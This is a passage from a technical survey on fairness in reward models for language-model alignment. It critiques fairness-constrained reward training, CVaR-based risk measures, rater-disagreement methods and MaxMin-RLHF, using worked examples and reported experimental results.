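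ρ + Õ(R/√T) + O( √( log(1/δ) / n_min ) )

The first term is the error left by incomplete training within a round. The second shrinks with more rounds. The third depends on n_min, the number of examples from the smallest group. This third term is about 0.17 for 100 examples and 0.017 for 10,000, at 95% confidence and ignoring an unspecified constant. So the guarantee is weakest when some group is small, and splitting people by several attributes at once makes the smallest group smaller.

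The proof assumes that the constraints are convex in the model's parameters, which allows averaging over rounds to preserve fairness. Neural networks don't generally meet this assumption, and averaging the parameters of networks trained from different random starts can produce a model that works worse than any of them.

The proof also assumes that the gap in average probabilities is at least as large as the gap in actual predictions, which is not always true. Suppose the reward model gives every preferred response in group 1 a probability of 0.6, and so ranks all of that group's pairs correctly. In group 2, it gives the preferred response a probability near 1 for 60% of pairs and near 0 for the other 40%. The average is about 0.6 in both groups, so the constraint measures almost no gap, but accuracy is 100% in group 1 and 60% in group 2.

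### Results on employment data and on a bias benchmark

Choi and colleagues first tested the method on ACSEmployment, a dataset for predicting whether people have a job. The table shows the gaps between groups; smaller gaps are better.

| Training | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Conditional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.877 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 0.062 |
| Demographic parity | 0.889 | 0.007 | 0.111 | 0.047 |
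| Equalised odds | 0.884 | 0.012 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| Conditional fairness | 0.884 | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.042 |

Each constraint produced the smallest gap on the criterion it targeted, and accuracy did not fall. Training for demographic parity barely changed the equalised odds gap, so a developer has to choose the right criterion in advance. The gaps without a constraint were noisy, at 0.037 ± 0.026 for demographic parity and 0.112 ± 0.132 for equalised odds. Employment also has a true outcome, so this experiment shows that the training loop works on the kind of problem the definitions were made for.

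For language models, the researchers trained reward models on PRISM, the set of chatbot ratings that Kirk and colleagues later followed up. They tested them on BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people. One question describes a man with a stack of papers and a man in a wheelchair arriving at a lawyer's office, and asks who could not understand the discussion. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A bias score measures how far wrong answers follow stereotypes, with zero meaning no bias. These are the scores on such ambiguous questions:

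| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Conditional fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, while accuracy on the same questions changed by between −1.3 and +4.4 percentage points. It is unclear how much of this is due to the constraints, because the comparison is with the original language model, not with a reward model trained on PRISM without constraints. Training on PRISM could itself have reduced bias. With the preferred response always first, demographic parity and equalised odds are the same requirement, yet Gemma's scores under them were 6.81 and 12.96. Either the training code ordered the pairs differently or results vary a lot from run to run.

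### Does a fair reward give a fair policy?

These BBQ scores come from choosing the answer with the highest reward, so they don't test a policy trained on that reward. Choi and colleagues give a theorem for such policies. If two policies are trained from the same reference policy with the same β, the first on an ordinary reward model and the second on a constrained one, the second policy's gap between groups is at most the first policy's gap plus the small excess allowed by the certificate.

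The theorem assumes that a reward with smaller gaps always produces a policy with smaller gaps, and this assumption already contains most of the conclusion. A reward model can be equally accurate for two groups but give much larger score differences on one group's prompts, and larger differences change the policy more. Even if the assumption holds, the theorem only guarantees a policy at least about as fair as the ordinary one, which may itself be very unfair.

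Under a separate bound, preference training can raise the reference policy's gap by at most √(2 · KL), where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy. A divergence of 0.02 allows an increase of 0.2. A divergence of 0.5 allows an increase of 1, the largest possible gap between two rates, so the bound is uninformative at or above that divergence. In the earlier example with responses a, b and c, the policy trained at β = 0.1 had a divergence of about 1.1, so the bound does not limit its gap.

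### Whose treatment becomes equal

Choi and colleagues allow the sensitive attribute to describe either the user or someone mentioned in the prompt, but BBQ measures only how a model treats people mentioned in prompts. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, likewise focus on people a model makes decisions about, such as loan applicants, and train a reward model to detect biased reasoning. Treating these people fairly matters, but it is a different problem from serving users well, so the admissions chatbot that stopped mentioning the Pell Grant could still score perfectly on BBQ.

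Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, object for a related reason to tests that swap "he" for "she" in a prompt, arguing that users seldom state their group and that different groups ask different questions. They propose that a reward model should give the same average reward to equally good responses to each group's own questions. They used eight academic fields as the groups, with 2,000 paper abstracts from each, and assumed that expert authors write equally good abstracts in every field. All eight reward models they tested gave significantly different average rewards to different fields.

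They also report that the two models ranked highest on a general leaderboard were the fairest, because the gap between their best- and worst-scoring fields was only 12% and 10% of the mean reward, compared with 40% to 263% for the others. But these percentages depend on the reward's zero point, which is arbitrary. If two fields average 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the mean. Adding 10 to every reward cuts it to 9% without changing the trained policy. A test that compares variation between fields with variation within them doesn't depend on the zero point, and on that test the top-ranked model was the second most uneven of the eight.

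A more serious problem for alignment is that the average-reward criterion counts reward differences that don't affect the trained policy. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so adding one point to the score of every physics answer, but not to economics answers, breaks parity between the subjects without changing the policy.

### Equal accuracy and welfare

Equal accuracy on each group's choices is closer to what users need, but it is still not the same as their welfare. In the running example, group A ranks the responses a, c, b and group B ranks them b, c, a, so whenever a shared reward model predicts A's choice correctly, it gets B's wrong. If everyone compares every pair, an ordinary reward model matches all of A's choices and none of B's.

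Exact parity in the average probabilities forces both groups to 50%, which happens only when a and b have the same reward. The reward of c can be anything:

| Reward of c, with a and b equal | Resulting policy | Risk to A | Risk to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Always c | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Same as a and b | Each response a third of the time | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Very low | Coin flip between a and b | 0.50 | 0.50 |

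All three policies come from reward models that satisfy the constraint perfectly, but "always c" is better for both groups than either of the others. Neither the constraint nor the training loss favors it; the loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal. Group B does better than under pooled training at β = 1, where the risks were 0.17 and 0.76, but only because the reward model has learned nothing, and group A does much worse.

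A reward model that is given the group label avoids the conflict, since it can match every choice in both groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tried something similar by learning separate preference patterns instead of one average. In a small noise-free experiment, overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. However, *PAFO* (2026) found that three existing methods for personalised reward models were less accurate for users with rarer preferences. It developed a training method that raised accuracy for these users without lowering it for the majority.

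The constraint can also apply to welfare itself. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximises a target population's expected reward, with the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy, while keeping a protected group's expected reward above a minimum. Suppose group A is the target population and group B must receive an average value of at least 0.5. Ignoring the penalty, the best policy gives c five-sixths of the time and a otherwise, with a risk of 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B. This protects group B without requiring equality. But, as with the worst-group objective, someone must first decide what a value of 0.5 means for group B, and then whether it is enough.

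## Averaging over the worst-off: conditional value at risk as a fairness measure

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst-off fraction of a population, such as the worst-off 40% of users. It lies between the average loss over all users and the average loss of the worst-off group. Researchers in finance use it to measure how much an investment loses in its worst outcomes. *Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) applied it to groups of people.

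### What a fairness risk measure must satisfy

Williamson and Menon call a model perfectly fair if every group has the same expected loss. This can't be the only aim, since the coin flip between a and b is perfectly fair in this sense but worse for both groups than "always c". Williamson and Menon therefore minimise the average risk plus a penalty for how much the risks vary:

R(L) = E[L] + D(L)

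Here L is the group risk of a randomly chosen user, so larger groups count for more, and D measures the variation. They don't fix D directly, but list seven axioms for R:

| Axiom | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | Blending two sets of group risks gives at most the blend of their scores | Otherwise, dividing people more finely could lower the score by itself |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every risk doubles the score | The units of loss should not affect the choice |
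| Monotonicity | If no group's risk rises, the score doesn't rise | An improvement for everyone should not count as a loss |
| Translation invariance | Adding a constant to every risk adds it to the score | A uniform shift makes nothing more or less fair |
| Lower semicontinuity | A technical condition | It avoids problems with limits |
| Aversity | Unequal risks score higher than their average | Inequality should cost something |
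| Law invariance | The score depends on the sizes and risks of the groups, not on which group is which | No group has special status |

In finance, a measure that meets the first five is a coherent risk measure.

Monotonicity rules out some natural-looking penalties. Suppose D is the standard deviation, and a policy gives group A, with weight 0.8, a risk of 0.4 and group B, with weight 0.2, a risk of 0. The score is the mean risk plus D, or 0.32 + 0.16 = 0.48. Raising group B's risk to 0.4 lowers the score to 0.40, although group B is worse off and nobody gains. Williamson and Menon also exclude the standard deviation, but they say it violates convexity, when it violates monotonicity.

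The axioms also help with training. If each group's risk is a convex function of the model's parameters, so is R, and training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Neural networks don't meet this condition, but lotteries do because a group's risk under a lottery is a weighted average of its risks under the components.

### The CVaR formula, from the average to the worst group

CVaR satisfies all seven axioms when the fraction is below 100%. If α is the worst-off fraction,

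CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + (1/α) · E[ max(L − t, 0) ] }

The best t is the loss at the edge of the worst-off fraction, and the second term adds the average excess above it. (Williamson and Menon instead use α for the fraction left out.) For "always a" and α = 40%, the best t is 0, and the value is 2.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.50. For "always c", the best t is 0.3, and the value is 0.3 + 2.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.35.

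| Worst-off fraction of users | Always a | Always c | Weight of one member of B, relative to one of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.325 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 4 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.40 | A no longer counts |

"Always a" is better for fractions above 60%, and "always c" is better below that. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, which Williamson and Menon link to the economist John Harsanyi's idea of an impartial observer who might turn out to be anyone. As the fraction shrinks, CVaR approaches the risk of the worst-off group, the standard associated with the philosopher John Rawls. In this example, it equals that risk at 20%, group B's share of users.

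If response b and lotteries are available too, CVaR selects "always c" for any fraction between 31% and 60%. Below 31% it selects the mixture of c and b that minimises the worst group's risk. So a developer who thinks that the last step from c to the mixture raises group A's risk too much can choose a fraction of, say, 40%. Neither the average nor the worst-group objective selects "always c" when lotteries are allowed.

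### What choosing the fraction commits a developer to

The fraction determines how much one person counts relative to another. Moving from a to c takes 0.3 from each member of group A and gives 0.6 to each member of group B. Group A has four times as many members, so its total loss is twice group B's total gain. The move is therefore worthwhile only if a member of B counts at least twice as much as a member of A. At a fraction of 60%, a member of B counts exactly twice as much.

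That rate depends on the size of the worst-off group. If group B were only 5% of users, the switch to "always c" would come at 15%, and a developer who had chosen 40% would deploy "always a". CVaR is guaranteed to be at least as high as a group's risk only if the fraction is no larger than the group's share. A developer who chooses 40% therefore accepts that a group of 5% may do very badly.

The result also depends on how groups are divided. Williamson and Menon's formula for finite data gives each group equal weight, whatever its size. With A and B as the two groups, "always c" then wins even at 100%, with a value of 0.35 against 0.50 for "always a". But if group A is split into four groups of 20% with identical preferences, the values return to 0.32 for "always c" and 0.20 for "always a", and "always a" wins.

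Like the worst-group objective, CVaR also depends on comparing levels of loss between people, which preference comparisons don't reveal.

Williamson and Menon found the expected trade-off in their experiments, which included predicting income with gender as the group attribute. Concentrating on a smaller worst-off fraction narrowed the gap between men's and women's true positive rates but reduced accuracy.

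### Protection without group labels

The same formula works when every person is a group of one, and then nobody needs to record group membership. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) set out the guarantee in *Alpha and Prejudice* that the average loss of the worst-off fraction α of people is at least as high as the risk of any group that makes up at least α of the population. This holds because no group can have a higher average loss than the same number of people chosen for having the highest losses, and narrowing that selection to the worst α cannot lower the average. Reducing the average loss of the worst-off 20% therefore lowers an upper bound on the risk of every group that makes up 20% or more of the population, including preference groups that nobody has identified.

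With "always a", the ceiling is exact, since the worst-off 20% are the members of group B. It is loose when the tail includes people from several groups. Suppose the developer records one response per user and the policy flips a coin between a and b. Half of the users get a worthless response, so the worst-off 20% have an average loss of 1, although each group's risk is only 0.5. For the mixture of c and b that is best for the worst-off group, the ceiling is 0.62, but that group's true risk is 0.364. "Always c" has a ceiling of 0.40, so the method without labels would choose it instead. This choice raises group B's risk by only 0.036, but the increase could be larger in other cases.

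Noise is a more serious problem. High losses can come from careless annotators or from prompts that no model answers well, and CVaR gives these cases the same extra weight it gives a neglected minority. If 10% of the comparisons are random mistakes, they can make up half of the worst 20%. Pooled comparisons contain no information that distinguishes these mistakes from a minority's real preferences.

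Li and colleagues identify outliers as a key risk of worst-case methods. They also argue that an example with a large loss isn't necessarily useful, because its gradient, the direction in which it would push the parameters, may be zero. Their method weights each example by how closely its gradient matches that of the worst-off fraction as a whole, and a variant uses the gradients to find and remove outliers. If the fraction is very small, each training step uses few examples and the model gets worse overall.

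The developer still needs to know what share of the population belongs to the smallest group they want to protect. Li and colleagues show how to estimate this share without learning who belongs to the group. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, they flip again and let the second coin decide the answer. If β is the proportion who say they belong, the true share is 2β − 1/2, so if 35% say they belong, the estimated share is 20%. Any participant can plausibly attribute their answer to the coin. The method works for attributes such as gender, but people can't report belonging to a preference group they have never heard of.

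### Recommendations for 22,178 shoppers

Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation*, compared CVaR over individuals with methods that use group labels. In one dataset, which holds the browsing histories of 22,178 shoppers, the model predicted the next item each shopper would view. The researchers grouped shoppers by the popularity of the items in their history and, separately, by its length, so each shopper belonged to two groups.

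The group-based methods give extra weight to groups with high training loss. They can use only one grouping at a time, so the researchers trained separate versions for popularity and for length. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right item appears nearer the top of a list of 20 recommendations.

| Training | Niche tastes | Popular tastes | Short history | Long history | Everyone |
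|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.212 | 0.238 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.223 |
| Group weights, by popularity | 0.216 | 0.247 | 0.194 | 0.240 | 0.230 |
| Group weights, by length | 0.224 | 0.251 | 0.201 | 0.265 | 0.236 |
| Group weights, by length, with smoothed losses | 0.225 | 0.253 | 0.202 | 0.280 | 0.237 |
| CVaR, no groups | 0.228 | 0.257 | 0.207 | 0.279 | 0.241 |

CVaR did best for every group except shoppers with long histories, for whom it came a close second. The worst-off group, shoppers with short histories, gained 11%. The results of the group-based methods depended heavily on the choice of groups. Weighting by history length helped even the niche group more than weighting by popularity did, which would have been hard to predict.

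Acharya and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer methods that need no groups. That seems reasonable for recommendations, but their results show little of the trade-off that makes protecting a minority difficult. Everyone gained, including shoppers with niche tastes, whose gain of about 7% was slightly less than that of shoppers with popular tastes. The researchers also chose the CVaR fraction that gave the best overall score on validation data, rather than the best score for the worst-off group. Much of the benefit may come from training on harder examples, which can't satisfy both groups when a language model must choose between a and b.

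### Overlapping groups and wrong labels

A model can treat women well on average, and Black people well on average, while treating Black women badly. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, address this by making each combination of attributes a group of its own and nesting coherent risk measures. Their method summarises the losses within each group, then combines the groups that share a true outcome, and finally combines the outcomes. For two groups, the middle step has this form, with the running example's shares filled in:

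0.8 · R_A + 0.2 · R_B + κ · 0.8 · 0.2 · |R_A − R_B|, with κ between 0 and 1

At κ = 0 this measure is the average, which favours "always a". At κ = 1, "always a" scores 0.36 and "always c" scores 0.336. The preference switches to "always c" at about κ = 0.83. Even the full penalty only raises group B's weight from 0.20 to 0.36, the same weight as under CVaR at 56%. The measure therefore gives only mild protection and can't reach the worst-group objective here. Dentcheva and Tian also describe a version that blends the average with CVaR, which can reach that objective.

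They tested the method on predicting who earns more than $50,000. With standard training, the lowest true positive rate among three racial groups was 74% of the highest, and the nested measure raised this ratio to 88%. Accuracy, as measured by the F1 score, rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.789. When they gave 20% of the training examples a wrong group label, the ratio was still 87%. This is encouraging for developers who have to guess people's groups, but the researchers chose the errors at random, and real guesses are likely to be worse for some groups than for others.

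In another experiment, Dentcheva and Tian trained models on Californian data to predict public health insurance coverage and tested them in eight states. The same ratio, now across five racial groups, rose from 75% to 82% on average. The F1 score improved in five states but fell in Texas (from 0.67 to 0.64), Florida and Georgia. Both experiments compare predictions with true outcomes, so they don't test whether the measure works for preferences.

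### Disagreement among raters as risk

In alignment, researchers have mostly applied these ideas to individual responses. An early example is the distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues, from 2023. Their reward model gives each response a mean score μ and a spread σ, and treats a choice between two responses as a comparison of independent random draws:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

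where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version replaces the normal curve with probabilities for a fixed list of scores. Both can detect disagreement that nobody labelled. In the first version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the data contained only helpfulness judgements, 77% with only harmlessness judgements, and 53% with the two combined.

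The method's success against harmful replies depended on scoring responses by the bottom 1% of the distribution. When the researchers used the mean instead, the same reward model scored the harmful reply higher 32% of the time, more often than an ordinary reward model did.

Comparisons alone may not show which response divides people. In the running example, every pair splits 80 to 20. One fit gives a wide spread of scores to response a, and narrow spreads, close together, to b and c, with c just ahead. Another gives the wide spread to b, and narrow ones to a and c, with a just ahead. Both fits can match the data arbitrarily closely, but scoring by the bottom 1% selects c under the first and a under the second. The normal version of the method could therefore protect group B or ignore it, depending on which fit training reaches.

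Ratings avoid this ambiguity. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, leave the language model unchanged and choose among several candidate responses by how different raters score them. For ratings r, the value of a response is

V = −(1/θ) · log( average of e^(−θr) )

where θ sets how much disagreement counts. When θ is close to zero, V is the average rating, and as θ grows it approaches the lowest rating. Suppose the raters match the user population in the running example and rate responses by their value to them. At θ = 1, response a scores 0.70 and c 0.68. At θ = 2, a falls to 0.59 while c stays at 0.68, so the method chooses c. A developer can also cap the difference between the average rating and V. At θ = 2 this is 0.21 for a and 0.002 for c, so a cap of 0.1 would exclude a.

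V satisfies most of Williamson and Menon's axioms but not positive homogeneity. Multiplying every rating by ten has the same effect on the choice as multiplying θ by ten, so a value of θ is meaningful only relative to the rating scale.

Zou and colleagues had several people rate responses to a standard set of chatbot prompts, and used different raters for selection and evaluation. The variant below picks the least divisive response among those whose V is close to the best.

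| Prompts | Selection rule | Average rating | Disagreement (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Highest average score | 7.56 | 0.67 |
| All | DARC variant | 8.08 | 0.55 |
| Most divisive 20% | Highest average score | 7.62 | 1.00 |
| Most divisive 20% | DARC variant | 8.34 | 0.65 |

The rule is designed to give up some average quality for less disagreement, yet it raised the average. This can't happen if the selection scores are exact, so the ordinary rule was probably choosing some responses whose high scores were errors. Zou and colleagues make the related argument that the more raters disagree about a response, the more ratings it takes to know its true average. The gains are real, but they don't show how much the method would help a minority when averages are already accurate.

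Protection also depends on who is on the panel. Five raters drawn at random would include nobody from group B a third of the time. When several human ratings aren't available, Zou and colleagues reword each response and measure how much a reward model's score changes. The size of this change correlates well with human disagreement, at 0.65, or 0.41 after controlling for average score and length. But a reward model trained on pooled data could score every rewording of response a highly, in which case the method would detect no disagreement. Zou and colleagues also report CVaR over the worst 10% of prompts, which measures how the method does on difficult prompts but not whether the same people lose each time.

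### Why the worst responses are not the worst-served people

Liu and colleagues' risk-averse training computes CVaR over one model's possible responses, all scored by a shared reward model, so it doesn't account for group B's loss. Reducing the fraction makes the policy avoid low-scoring responses more strongly, including group B's favourite, b, which has the lowest score.

Including the Kullback-Leibler penalty doesn't help. Liu and colleagues subtract it from the reward of each response before they take the tail, so the quantity they average is

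r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

For the ideal policy of ordinary preference training, this equals β log Z(x) for every response, where Z(x) is the same constant as in the derivation of DPO. The average over the worst 1% of responses therefore equals the overall average, which is the highest that any policy can reach. If a model could represent any policy and training worked perfectly, every fraction would produce the same policy as ordinary training. At β = 1, group B's risk under that policy is 0.76. Real models fall short of this ideal, so the fraction can still change their behaviour, but only by changing how often they give responses that the shared reward model scores badly.

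## One policy for the group with the lowest reward: MaxMin-RLHF

Group B's loss can influence training only if the reward includes it. MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model for each group and trains one shared policy to raise the average reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. Chakraborty and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, bringing the worst-group objective into language-model alignment. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) describes it as the standard framework for fairness between groups with different preferences.

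### What a single reward model costs a group

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem about ordinary preference training. They define a group's alignment gap as

gap(u) = F_u(π_u) − F_u(π)

where F_u is the average reward of group u minus the Kullback-Leibler penalty, π_u is the best policy for that group alone, and π is the policy trained on everyone's pooled comparisons. The theorem gives a lower bound:

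gap(u) ≥ λ / (64 β² L) · ε (1 − η(u)) / D²

| Term | Meaning | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| η(u) | The group's share of the feedback | A smaller share raises it |
| ε | How distinctive the group's choices are | A more distinctive group raises it |
| β | Strength of the Kullback-Leibler penalty | A stronger penalty lowers it |
| D | Maximum length of the feature vectors, the lists of numbers that represent prompts and responses | Longer vectors lower it |
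| λ | Smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, near zero if some features are almost redundant | A larger value raises it |
| L | 1 divided by the smallest probability that a policy gives any response | A larger value lowers it |

Chakraborty and colleagues measure how far apart two groups are by the total variation distance between their choices. For a single pair of responses, this is the difference in how often the two groups pick the first one. ε is the distance from group u to some reference group, minus the largest distance from any other group to that reference group. The theorem applies only if ε is positive, so group u must be farther from the reference group than any other group is.

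Suppose group A picks response a over response b 90% of the time and group B does so 10% of the time. With 80% of the feedback from group A, the proof goes as follows:

1. With unlimited data, the pooled reward model predicts the mixture of the groups' choices. Here it predicts that people pick a 74% of the time.
2. This prediction differs from the group's own choices by at least ε(1 − η(u)). Group B's 10% is 64 points from 74%, which is 0.8 times the 80-point distance between the groups. Group A's 90% is only 16 points away.
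3. The rewards are linear, meaning that each is a weighted sum of the features. The predicted probabilities can then change by at most 4D times the change in the weights, so the pooled weights are at least ε(1 − η(u)) / (4D) from the group's own.
4. Different rewards lead to different policies, so the pooled policy scores below π_u on the group's own reward.

The last step of the proof contains two errors. It uses the distance between the weights where it should use the square of that distance. It also drops the log Z(x) term from the formula that links rewards to policies, and so treats any difference in reward as a difference in policy, even though adding a constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged. The bound on the gap is therefore unproven as stated. Even if it were proven, it would barely constrain the gap, because any particular long response has a tiny probability, which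 makes L enormous and the bound almost zero.

The conclusion survives, because the gap has an exact expression. Substituting the DPO formula for the reward into F_u gives

gap(u) = β · KL(π ‖ π_u)

This gap is zero only if the pooled policy is the group's ideal policy. If β = 1 and the reference policy gives a and b equal probability, the gap in the example is 1.16 for group B and 0.10 for group A. For comparison, each group values its favourite response 2.2 points above the other response.

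The same expression applies to any shared policy, however a developer trains it. No shared policy can match two different ideals, so MaxMin also leaves a gap. If each group values its favourite response at 2.2 and the other at 0, MaxMin produces responses a and b equally often, and both groups have a gap of 0.51. Only a group-conditioned policy could remove the gap for both.

Two of the theorem's assumptions often fail. The theorem assumes that a single reward model can reproduce the mixture, but Shirali and colleagues proved that one usually cannot. It also assumes that one group is the most distinctive. If we split group B into two halves with identical preferences, ε is zero and the theorem gives no bound for either half, although pooled training serves their members as badly as before.

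Real pipelines can also give a minority less weight than its share. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that many prominent developers reduce annotators' judgements to a majority vote before training. If five random users judge each pair in the running example, group B outvotes group A only about 6% of the time, even though it makes up a fifth of the users.

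### The egalitarian rule and the training loop

Chakraborty and colleagues take their remedy from social choice theory, citing the economist Amartya Sen. The egalitarian rule tells a society to maximise the utility of its worst-off member. For a policy it becomes

max over π of [ min over u of E[ r_u(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

MaxMin-RLHF applies the maxmin rule to groups rather than individuals, so it protects the average member of the worst-off group. Someone with unusual tastes within that group may still do badly. A group's size does not affect its priority.

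Zhong and colleagues place the rule in a family of welfare measures that also includes the average of the groups' values and their geometric mean, known as Nash welfare. In the running example, with groups weighted equally, maximizing either the average or the geometric mean leads to "always c". Maximizing the minimum leads to the mixture of 10/11 c and 1/11 b, which gives each group a value of 0.636.

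The training loop needs to know which user made each comparison, but not the user's age, gender or any other attribute:

1. Choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each user to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that user's choices taken together.
3. Retrain each reward model on its users' comparisons, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
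4. Calculate the current policy's average reward under each model and find the lowest.
5. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, less the Kullback-Leibler penalty, and return to step 4.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when group membership is unknown. For example, if one reward model gives a user's three choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, the products are 0.50 and 0.07. The user joins the first model's group because its product is higher. For step 5, Chakraborty and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

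Each update uses only the worst-off group's reward and discards the others, as *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) objects, but the worst-off group changes during training. In the running example, a policy that starts with equal probabilities gives group A an average value of 0.567 and group B 0.533, so the first update uses B's reward. This moves the policy towards b until A falls behind, and the next updates then use A's reward. With small steps and no penalty, about four in every eleven updates eventually use A's reward and seven use B's, and the policy settles near the mixture of c and b.

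MaxMin's result depends on averaging each group's rewards before taking the minimum. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, instead combine people's rewards for each response separately, using a family of formulas that runs from the average to the minimum. The minimum reward is 0 for a, 0 for b and 0.6 for c, so a policy trained on this minimum always gives c. This leaves group B at 0.6, below the 0.636 that MaxMin achieves for both groups. Taking the minimum for each response also prevents a group's gains on some prompts from offsetting its losses on others.

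### Experiments with film reviews and simulated users

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the simulated feedback, 80% of comparisons favored the more positive of two reviews, as scored by a sentiment classifier, and the other 20% favored the shorter one. A policy trained on a single reward model wrote very positive reviews but did little to meet the minority's preference for short ones, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short.

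The two groups' preferences conflict only mildly in this experiment, so it is an easier test than one where the groups want opposite things. The majority hardly cared about length and the minority was indifferent to sentiment, so a short positive review suited both. Pooled training missed this option, even though it would have hardly lowered the majority's reward.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of opposed preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, using a one-line instruction for each. In the first dataset, the majority wanted responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the minority wanted responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The first three columns below show how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column gives the average of the two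 accuracies, weighted by group size.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Accuracy over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.689 |

At 10:1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than random guessing. Its accuracy over all users was still about the same as with balanced groups, so a developer who tested it on a representative sample without separating the groups would see no sign of a problem.

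By the fourth round, clustering had put every user in the right group on all three datasets. But the researchers told the algorithm to look for two groups, and the simulated users in each group all followed the same instruction. Ali and colleagues' raters would be much harder to sort because they disagreed nearly as much within demographic groups as between them.

Next, the researchers trained policies and had GPT-4 judge them against the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table shows how often each policy won by each group's standard.

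| Group | MaxMin | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand (majority) | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| PhD level (minority) | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise (majority) | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Very informative (minority) | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Friendly and funny (majority) | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly (minority) | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

At a ratio of 10:1, MaxMin beat single-reward training for every group, and by at least 10 points for each minority. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the agreement across the three datasets is more convincing than any one result.

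The comparison with 10:1 probably overstates the method's benefit, though. The researchers describe training MaxMin's reward models on an even split of users, so the fairer comparison is with single-reward training at 1:1. Against that baseline, the minorities gain only 8, 2 and 3 points. Switching single-reward training from 10:1 to 1:1 gained them 7 to 8 points, so balancing the feedback accounts for most of the improvement on two of the three datasets. Mukherjee and colleagues later found that MaxMin itself performs poorly for a minority that supplies much less than 20% of the data.

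One model can improve on the original both for people who want simple answers and for people who want answers only a specialist could follow. If the two groups always disagreed about which answer was better, their win rates would add up to 100%. Under MaxMin they add up to 117.5%, so some of the improvement must be in qualities that both groups value.

### Which group has the lowest reward?

Step 4 of the loop compares reward levels between groups, which preference comparisons don't reveal. Adding 0.5 to group B's values was enough to change the best policy in the earlier example, and adding 10 makes the problem plainer:

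| Rewards | Group with the lowest reward | Resulting policy, without the penalty | Risk to A | Risk to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | Alternates | c with probability 10/11, b with 1/11 | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| 10 added to group B's | Always A | Always a | 0 | 1 |
| 10 added to group A's | Always B | Always b | 1 | 0 |

All three rows fit the comparisons equally well. With 10 added to B's rewards, B appears better off than A even when it receives a worthless response, so the method meant to protect B trains the policy entirely for A. More data would not help, because the added constant cancels out of every comparison.

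Such offsets can easily arise in practice, because MaxMin trains its reward models separately and the usual loss doesn't depend on the average level of their scores. That level may reflect something arbitrary, such as a model's starting weights. The published algorithm has no step that puts the groups on a common scale.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, note that economists and philosophers have long doubted whether anyone can compare utility between people, and therefore strongly prefer methods whose result stays the same if someone's rewards are shifted or rescaled. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that several well-known ways of combining preferences amount to adding up utilities in different units. Each can be justified by its own axioms, but choosing between them still means choosing what to hold equal between people.

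### Ways to put groups on a common scale

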